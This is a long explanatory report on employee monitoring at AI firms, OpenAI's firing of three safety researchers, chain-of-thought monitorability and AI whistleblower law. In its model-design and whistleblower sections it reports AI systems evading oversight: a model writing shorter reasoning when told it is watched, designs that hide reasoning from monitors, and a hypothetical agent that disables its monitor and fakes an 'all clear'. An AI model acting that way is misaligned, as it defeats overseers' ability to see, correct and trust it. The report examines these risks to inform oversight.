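A keystroke log also records passwords unless the software leaves those fields out, whereas a screenshot of a login page usually shows only dots. Anyone who reads the log may then be able to open the original files as well as the screenshots of them. *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review*, from the security software company Malwarebytes, describes keystroke and screenshot data as high-risk by design because it often contains secrets. A thief in a large code repository has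 to work out which files matter, but screenshots show which ones the company's specialists actually open. Meta's exposed data also included sensitivity ratings from 1 to 4. If those ratings described the recordings, a thief could have used them to decide where to start.

Encryption would have solved only part of this. It protects data from someone who steals a disk or copies the raw files, but the system normally decrypts a record for any account with permission to read it, and at Meta every account had that permission.

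The same stored data can also discourage internal criticism. A safety researcher might draft a Slack message complaining about her manager, then delete it without sending it. If the recorder has captured the draft, the manager may be able to read it, and the researcher would have no way of knowing.

### Hubstaff at xAI and screenshots at Google

xAI's monitoring had a more conventional purpose. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had told the "tutors" who help to train its chatbot, Grok, to install Hubstaff, a commercial tracking program. Tutors without a company laptop were to put it on their own computers. Hubstaff can record which websites and applications a person uses and how active the mouse and keyboard are, and it can take screenshots. xAI presented it as a way to understand how tutors spent their working time. Such a program needs to know whose activity it is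 measuring, which MCI did not. On a personal computer it also sits beside the employee's bank statements and private messages, and the employer can't lock down or wipe the machine as it could its own laptop. Some employers go further and ask to inspect personal phones when they investigate leaks.

Google has looked for leaks more directly. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2021 that an employee could attract the attention of Google's security team by taking screenshots on a work device while running an encrypted messaging service. Each action is innocent by itself, but someone doing both might be sending a document to a journalist or a competitor, or showing a lawyer evidence of harassment. Linwei Ding copied text into a notes program, which would not have matched this pattern.

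Access rules can also affect employees who are organising. In December 2020, officials of the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law in private companies, issued a complaint against Google. It alleged, but did not rule, that Google had unlawfully monitored and questioned employees who were later fired. One of them, Laurence Berland, had looked at colleagues' calendars while organising against Google's work with a firm known for helping employers resist unions. Google said the employees had broken its security rules.

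### What employers must disclose

US federal law does not generally require private employers to tell staff about computer monitoring. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting messages, with exceptions for consent and for some monitoring in the ordinary course of business. Employers therefore have a strong reason to obtain written consent at hiring.

Some states require more. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to tell new employees in writing, get their acknowledgement and post a notice. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice, but none of the three states gives employees a right to refuse monitoring. In California, where Meta has its headquarters, privacy law lets employees of large companies find out what personal data their employer collects, ask the employer to correct or delete it, and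 limit some uses of sensitive data. The petitioners cited these rights, which have many exceptions and mostly help people after collection has begun.

The flyers cited the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, To Vima reported. The law protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Petitioning against compulsory monitoring fits that description well. The law generally does not protect an employee who complains only on her own behalf, and it excludes supervisors, so the engineering manager who asked Bosworth about opting out may not have been protected. Separate whistleblower laws cover some reports of crimes and dangers.

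An employer also may not spy on employees' organising, and a company that records everyone's Slack messages for another purpose could capture messages about organising too. In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then the labour board's general counsel, proposed that the board presume monitoring unlawful if, as a whole, it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organising. Her acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

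Meta ran MCI only in the United States, and European law is the most likely reason. According to Artvoice, Italy forbids electronic monitoring to track productivity, and German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a company could not use a keylogger's records to justify dismissing a programmer, because it had installed the keylogger without a concrete suspicion against him. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thought that a programme like Meta's would probably also violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Asking staff for consent would not easily solve that, since European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Even so, when a European employee wrote to an American colleague, the message appeared on a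 screen that Meta was recording.

### What monitoring does to trust and speaking up

Employers have reasons to monitor staff. Google caught Ding, though late, by reviewing his network activity, and would have had much less evidence without logs. Monitoring can also deter theft. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants belonging to five companies that had installed software to detect theft by waiters. It compared the restaurants before and after installation, using those that had not yet installed the software as a baseline. Theft fell, and an earlier version of the study put the average rise in revenue at about 7 per cent. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from dismissals. But monitoring is easier in a restaurant, where the till records exactly what each waiter sold, than at an AI developer, where no comparable record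 exists of a researcher describing an idea to a friend.

Research across workplaces in general has found little benefit from monitoring. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people and found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, which is practically zero, and 0.11 with stress. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly.) A separate analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with behaviour that harms the employer, such as taking unauthorised breaks.

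These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people, so monitoring in itself doesn't ruin most workplaces. The averages combine laboratory experiments with surveys and include practices much milder than continuous screenshots. Ravid and colleagues also found that employees had better attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive. MCI did poorly on both counts, at least at first, because it was compulsory, captured the content of screens and, according to Reuters, collected more than Meta had described.

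The evidence that monitoring reduces trust is weaker. Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015) surveyed 500 Australian employees and found that those under more electronic monitoring trusted management less. The link held for manual workers but not for non-manual workers, whose jobs are more like those of AI researchers. This kind of survey also can't show whether monitoring reduced trust or distrustful managers chose to monitor.

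For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Bernstein placed observers among the workers at a mobile-phone factory in southern China. They saw workers hiding faster methods whenever managers could watch, so even managers who watched closely didn't know how their best workers did the job. When Bernstein hung curtains around some production lines as an experiment, output on those lines rose by around 10 to 15 per cent, apparently because workers could try things out without having to explain them. Assembling phones differs a great deal from AI research, but researchers too may keep a half-formed worry to themselves if they expect somebody to read it before they have checked it.

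By Bansal's count, more than 1,600 Meta employees signed the petition while the software was running, and an engineer reported the exposed databases, so monitoring did not silence everyone. Nobody has counted the employees who had something to report in those two months but decided not to type it on a monitored computer.

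## OpenAI's leak investigation and the firing of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked on making the company's AI systems safe. They say they had warned colleagues that new model designs could make those systems harder to understand and control, and they deny leaking anything. OpenAI denies that it fired them for speaking up, and it has published none of its evidence.

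### From the Astra article to the letter

A month earlier, on 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, but that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their "thinking". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" without giving details, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). He also worried publicly about a race among AI companies to build models that nobody can monitor.

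Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about OpenAI's model designs. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He denies giving confidential information to The Information and says he never shares it with reporters.

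About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

OpenAI did not name anyone in its first public statement. It said the employees had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures and that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Early reports, such as Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, said the researchers had given private information to an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not identify.

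On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors and the groups that oversee safety at the company. They denied being the source of the Astra article. They also asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and not to use the firings as a "pretext" for ending its partnerships with outside evaluators, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. The Associated Press (2026) noted that OpenAI did not give a more specific reason for the firings.

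### What each researcher did, according to both sides

The second column of this table relies on the researchers' own accounts, because OpenAI has not published the reasons it gave them.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to the evaluator METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings |
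| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked to lose that access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

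Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during its inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, so Korbak had a work reason to talk to him. He did so on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

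The researchers said in their letter that the inquiry was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along, according to Financial Express. That would be a good defence for picking the wrong app, but a much weaker one for revealing a protected design. OpenAI has not said which it thinks Korbak did.

Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree on limits. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would let models reason longer while writing less down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI then authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company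 secrets.

If that permission was only to discuss the proposal, it might not have extended to sending the text, or to explaining over Signal which project had prompted it. Secrets are also hard to remove from a document about model designs. Balesni could have deleted every codename and number and still shown an expert which idea OpenAI's staff were worried about. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether he did.

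Wang's case seems to have little to do with model designs. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox so that she could help with recruiting. Nearly a year before the firing, when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT team to remove it. They did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She told the executive immediately and again asked the IT team to remove her access. If her account is right, OpenAI failed for months to apply least privilege to an executive's mailbox.

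Wang's request to the IT team should be easy to check, but a mail log can't show whether she opened a message deliberately. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing the inbox, but the company says the access itself was not a problem. It may have objected to how she used what she read, but it has not said so, and Wang says she did not share the email's contents.

### Disappearing messages and missing evidence

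Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them. With disappearing messages turned on, the app also deletes each message from both devices after a set time. OpenAI can search its own Slack without asking anyone, but to read a Signal conversation it needs one of those devices, and the messages may already have been deleted.

Korbak said that people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice". These messages protect a company's information if someone steals an employee's phone. But once they are gone, an investigator cannot tell whether a conversation was about scheduling or a secret design, and an innocent employee cannot show which it was. OpenAI had a reasonable interest in keeping a record of what its staff told METR, and could have done so by telling everyone at the start of the inquiry to use only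 Slack. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave that instruction.

An employee can refuse to unlock a personal phone, but will probably expect a refusal to count against them. The phone may also hold messages to a lawyer or to a colleague who is worried about the company.

### What outsiders cannot judge

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, which written rule each of them broke or whether the phones contained evidence of a leak. It has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source, although its article prompted the investigation. The researchers say they never received a written explanation.

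OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. There are ordinary reasons for this, since publishing detailed evidence might expose the secret the company was trying to protect or help the other side in a lawsuit. But in its reply of 9 October, OpenAI accused the three researchers by first name. After that, keeping the details private protected the company at least as much as the researchers.

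Several explanations fit the public facts. One of the researchers may have revealed a protected design. Investigators may have wrongly assumed that deleted messages were incriminating. Or managers who had tired of the researchers' objections may have enforced a rule that they let other people break. More than one of these could be true, since an employer can punish a real breach more harshly if it dislikes the employee. It would help to know whether other employees messaged METR's staff on Signal during the inquiry and whether they kept their jobs.

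OpenAI's directors are much better placed to find out. They could ask for the policy on outside communications, the record of Balesni's permission and Wang's requests to the IT team. OpenAI could provide all three without revealing a model's design to the public.

### Why a model's design is the hard case

Most language models pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word or part of a word. To do a longer calculation, a model has to write down intermediate results and feed them back in, as a person might when multiplying large numbers. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can therefore help show how a model does difficult tasks. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this way of seeing how models make decisions. Wang was also an author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind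 and Meta.

The keywords attached to The Information's article include "recurrent depth", a design in which a model runs its internal numbers through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next word. Suppose a model has 50 layers and needs 5,000 layer steps to solve a problem. If it runs through all the layers once per word, it writes 100 words, and a monitor can see a new word after every 50 steps. If it runs through them four times per word, it writes only 25 words, with 200 hidden steps before each one. Real models don't exchange words for loops this neatly, but a design like this can increase the reasoning that a model does out of sight.

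OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra works this way, but it acknowledged in Astra's system card, a safety document published at launch, that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. Infobae reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought led it to write a shorter one. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, uses the term "neuralese" for the dense internal representations that can speed up a model's thinking while making it more opaque. That opacity could seriously hinder investigations. Greenblatt wrote that the Hugging Face investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought.

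The design is also a valuable trade secret. A competitor who learns that recurrent depth works in a very large model might avoid months of failed experiments, and one sentence is enough to tell them. But an evaluator who doesn't know about the design may misread the evidence. A short, harmless chain of thought could mean that the model did little reasoning, or that it did most of its reasoning out of the evaluator's view. Evaluators can test a model without holding its weights, but explaining the design to them reveals the idea. When Anthropic offered METR access close to an employee's, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

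OpenAI's system card offers a partial solution, because a company can publish how well monitors detect bad behaviour in a model's reasoning without explaining which part of the design made detection easier or harder. OpenAI has also released its monitorability tests for others to use. But a company gets a test score only after it has trained the model, whereas Balesni wanted companies to agree beforehand not to pursue certain designs.

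Such an agreement has to define what it forbids. Every company, whether or not it signed, would infer from a ban on recurrent depth that the technique was probably worth trying. A minimum score on a monitorability test would reveal less, but a company under pressure could train its models to do well on the test while they became harder to monitor in use. An inspector might eventually have to see the designs anyway, and OpenAI and its competitors would then have to trust that inspector with their secrets.

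### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and his firing in 2024

OpenAI had already fired a safety researcher after he shared a document with outsiders. In April 2024 The Information reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had posted its advert for an insider-risk investigator by mid-January, a few months after the board fired and reinstated Sam Altman, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

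In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. He sent the memo to board members after a major security incident. By his account, as summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, the HR department gave him an official warning for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

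The alleged leak concerned a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had written down ideas about the safety and security measures future AI would need and shared them with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first checked the document for sensitive material, and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028.

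He also said OpenAI had told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just giving him a warning. Before that, investigators had asked about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

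thezvi concluded that OpenAI seemed to be treating the raising of concerns as a threat. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, that is a fair conclusion, since a company should not punish an employee for telling its directors about a security problem. But it depends mostly on one man's report of private conversations.

Aschenbrenner could identify the document and the sentence to which OpenAI objected, so people can judge for themselves whether a planning date was much of a secret, given how often AI executives discuss such dates in public. Korbak, Balesni and Wang have had no comparable explanation to publish. However, Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI linked his firing to his memo. The three researchers have described nothing so direct, and infer a motive from the timing, their earlier objections and the lack of a detailed explanation. Balesni says that directors and executives supported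 his work with outsiders, whereas Aschenbrenner says he was warned for going to the board.

### Using ChatGPT to trace leakers

In February 2026 The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's security staff looked for leakers using a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appeared, they reportedly gave the text to the model, which suggested possible sources by finding files or Slack channels that contained the same information and identifying who could read them.

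It's unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone, and none of the published accounts of the 2026 firings mentions it. OpenAI later said that its models had helped to trace the recorder in its conference room, which makes the report more believable but doesn't confirm it.

Suppose an article contains a detail from a Slack channel with 24 members, about as many as the one where Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal. The model could narrow the suspects from thousands of employees to 24 within minutes. It could not identify which of them had talked, or whether the reporter had heard the detail from someone who was never in the channel. Investigators would still have to decide whose phone to ask for first. A researcher who openly works with outside safety groups would be an obvious choice, while a leaker who had never shown interest in the subject might escape notice.

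Leak investigations are more effective when few people have access to a project. If only six people know about it, any disclosure points to one of them, even if it was a complaint to a regulator. A safety researcher in such a small group may therefore have better information than anyone else but less chance of reporting it anonymously.

### Whether the firings deter staff from talking to evaluators

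Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. The three had made a similar claim in their letter. Both accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, although frightened employees would also be more likely to confide in them than in the company. No current employee appears to have confirmed the claim by name, which would be expected if people were afraid, but also if the claim were wrong.

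The researchers' posts from September give OpenAI some support. On 10 September, Balesni wrote on X that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Both kept their jobs for at least a couple of weeks afterwards, so OpenAI does not seem to have fired people immediately for public criticism. But the posts also made the two men unusually visible, and colleagues who had seen the posts would have had reason to wonder what the firings meant for other critics.

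Complaints about a climate of fear also predate these firings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), a group of insiders publicly called for better whistleblower protection in June 2024, and OpenAI answered that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline". If some staff were already cautious in 2024, it's hard to say how much the events of 2026 added. The hotline doesn't solve the problem Korbak describes, because an employee can use it to report a concern but not to find out what she may tell METR.

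People with inside knowledge have continued to talk to journalists. In November, a Reuters investigation cited five people familiar with OpenAI's security. But some of them may have left the company or spoken before October, and it is safer to talk to a reporter anonymously than to answer an evaluator's questions in a meeting a manager knows about. Evaluators could provide better evidence. METR dealt with OpenAI's staff before the firings and has since agreed to work with them again, so it could compare how freely they answer. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

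OpenAI says that its employees debate safety every day, that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. It also says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* contrasts this with Balesni's claim that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

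Even if OpenAI's account of its motives is accurate, the firings could deter employees from permitted conversations. Employees who know only that someone who worked with METR mishandled sensitive information can't tell what that person did wrong, so the easiest way to stay safe is to avoid METR. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators, without discussing anyone's case. Korbak has asked AI companies for such rules.

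On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations for a first phase of assessments by embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, and published protocols for them. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings to abandon outside evaluation altogether, which it had not done. But according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. The new arrangements limit which employees the evaluators may talk to. These arrangements would probably not have covered an exchange like his with Greenblatt, which concerned a proposal for the whole industry rather than the assessment of a particular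 model.

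## What the law lets employees disclose

Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger, even if their employer has broken no law. The protection covers only reports made to a short list of recipients, which does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee also needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists, and she may not have them if her company has kept her out of the relevant project.

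### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to promise never to disparage it. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which would only have covered secrets, a non-disparagement agreement could have stopped him from criticising a safety plan that OpenAI had published. The company backed down after press coverage and told former employees that it would not enforce such terms.

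In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts, and to protect employees who went public after every other route had failed. Fifteen months later, California's legislature passed SB 53, which gave them part of what they wanted.

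### Who may report what, and to whom

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* used public information and identified only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Companies often keep their computing totals private, so the true number may have been higher.

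California's SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to attack a model and find its weaknesses. The law does not mention former employees.

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to property damage of more than $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime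 such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

This is a high threshold. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough, whereas New York protects employees who report a danger of significant harm to one person. The institute also notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks and other crimes that a person directs a model to commit, however large. An employee who reported an executive for secretly using a model to attack a rival would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

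A covered employee may also report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risk or by ignoring its published safety framework. Other employees can report these violations too, under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers every industry.

Under SB 53, covered employees may make either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the institute doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The law does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

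### What an employer may not do

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for such a report or use any rule, policy or contract to prevent it. A company can still compartmentalise its research, but it can't use a project's secrecy agreement to stop a covered employee from calling the attorney general. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo could not lawfully block that call either, though SB 53 would not prevent the agreement from forbidding criticism in a newspaper.

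Retaliation is hard to prove, because companies rarely admit it. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for a covered employee to win. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. But this rule might not have helped the OpenAI executive, since her objections may not have concerned a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

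A court can also order a company to suspend its action against an employee while the case continues, and must consider whether the firing would frighten other covered employees. The fines for retaliation are small. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A successful lawsuit could cost the company more, because the employee can claim damages and legal fees.

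Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it is entitled to monthly updates on the company's investigation and response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This would make it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint.

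An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. She could therefore lose her job over an honest but poorly supported report if her employer identifies her. The law does not forbid the company from trying to identify her, and the institute thinks companies will often succeed.

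### What developers must report about internal use

A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and SB 53 requires a public report on the model only by the time of release. A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. It must send a summary of any assessment of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary, and SB 53 does not give the office a right to inspect the underlying tests.

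All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it and state whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three require actual harm: unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

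The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it was an incident of the fourth kind. Lawyers could argue either way about that, because the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation designed to elicit hacking but presumably not deception of OpenAI.

### An engineer who sees one log

In a hypothetical case, an engineer maintains the system that schedules computing jobs at a large AI developer. She notices in a log that an AI agent has switched off the program monitoring it and then sent the "all clear" message that the program normally sends. She cannot open the agent's chain of thought, the test results or the incident log, because she has no clearance for the project.

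She may not be a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI describes a broad reading of the definition, which would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, and a narrow one, which would include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. No court appears to have settled the question. She has a reasonable argument for being covered if her duties include keeping the monitoring program running, but a much weaker one if she only schedules jobs.

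Even if the law covers her, she has to show reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger. Roughly, a court would ask whether a reasonable person with her information could have believed the same thing, so she needn't prove that she is right. But she doesn't know whether the agent is capable of serious harm, or whether the log came from a test in which the safety team had tempted it to disable the monitor. A safety researcher who could read the agent's reasoning might settle both questions in an hour. The engineer has only one alarming log, which a company's lawyer could easily call ambiguous.

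If she isn't covered, she needs reasonable cause to believe the company has broken a law. The company might have failed to report the incident within 15 days, but she can't check, because the state keeps these reports out of public records. The institute notes that this gives a company a reason to tell staff when it has reported an incident, since an employee who knows is less likely to go to the attorney general.

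The company's published safety framework may help her more. If the company promises there to run a monitor on every agent in internal use, her log is direct evidence that it broke the promise, which would violate SB 53 if the company is a large developer. She would not need access to anything else. If the company promises only "appropriate oversight", she has nothing definite to compare with the log.

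She could look for more evidence, but SB 53 gives her no right to open files outside her project. Her employer could discipline her for breaking its access rules and say the discipline had nothing to do with her report. She could take the log to her manager, though section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed the log showed a violation. The company doesn't have to let her use the anonymous channel if she isn't a covered employee. The institute thinks any employee who used the channel to report illegal conduct would have legal protection.

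Compartmentalisation can therefore weaken an employee's legal protection even if the company intended it only to stop theft. The company could avoid much of this problem by opening the channel to all staff and having someone with access across projects follow up their reports. The engineer would then need to describe only what she had seen.

### Trade secrets and the case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to object to a general right to disclose. An engineer who has seen one log may misread it, and a public accusation would be hard to withdraw. A disclosure describing an unfixed security flaw could help an attacker, and one describing a new model design could help a competitor. A dishonest employee might claim to be a whistleblower after taking documents for a rival.

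These arguments apply much more strongly to going to the press than to reporting confidentially to the state. SB 53 keeps employees' reports, incident reports and summaries about internal use out of California's public records. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use reports to staff who need to know. Before state officials pass an incident report or an employee's report to other parts of government, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity. The public will see only anonymised, combined figures, in annual reports due from January 2027.

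A developer may also remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the original for five years. An employee without access to the original cannot compare the two versions, although a court might later be able to.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects an employee or contractor from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would help an employee who reported that her company had lied about a test, but it might not help one who reported a dangerous model design that broke no law. SB 53 would still forbid a frontier developer from retaliating against the second employee if she was a covered employee with reasonable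 cause for concern.

### Protection in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks covering relatives would be useful in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

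The directive protects reports about breaches of the law, which may include reports of danger like those SB 53 protects. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count. A company that ignores a serious danger may therefore be in breach for that reason alone.

The engineer with one log would probably be better off under the European rules. They protect reasonable suspicions, including suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. She would not be liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Like an employee in California, she could go straight to the authorities, but she could also go public if the authorities failed to act in time or if she had reasonable grounds to think the public was in imminent danger. However,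 the directive works through the laws of each member state, so an engineer employed in San Francisco probably could not rely on it, even if her company sold the model in Europe.

### The federal bill

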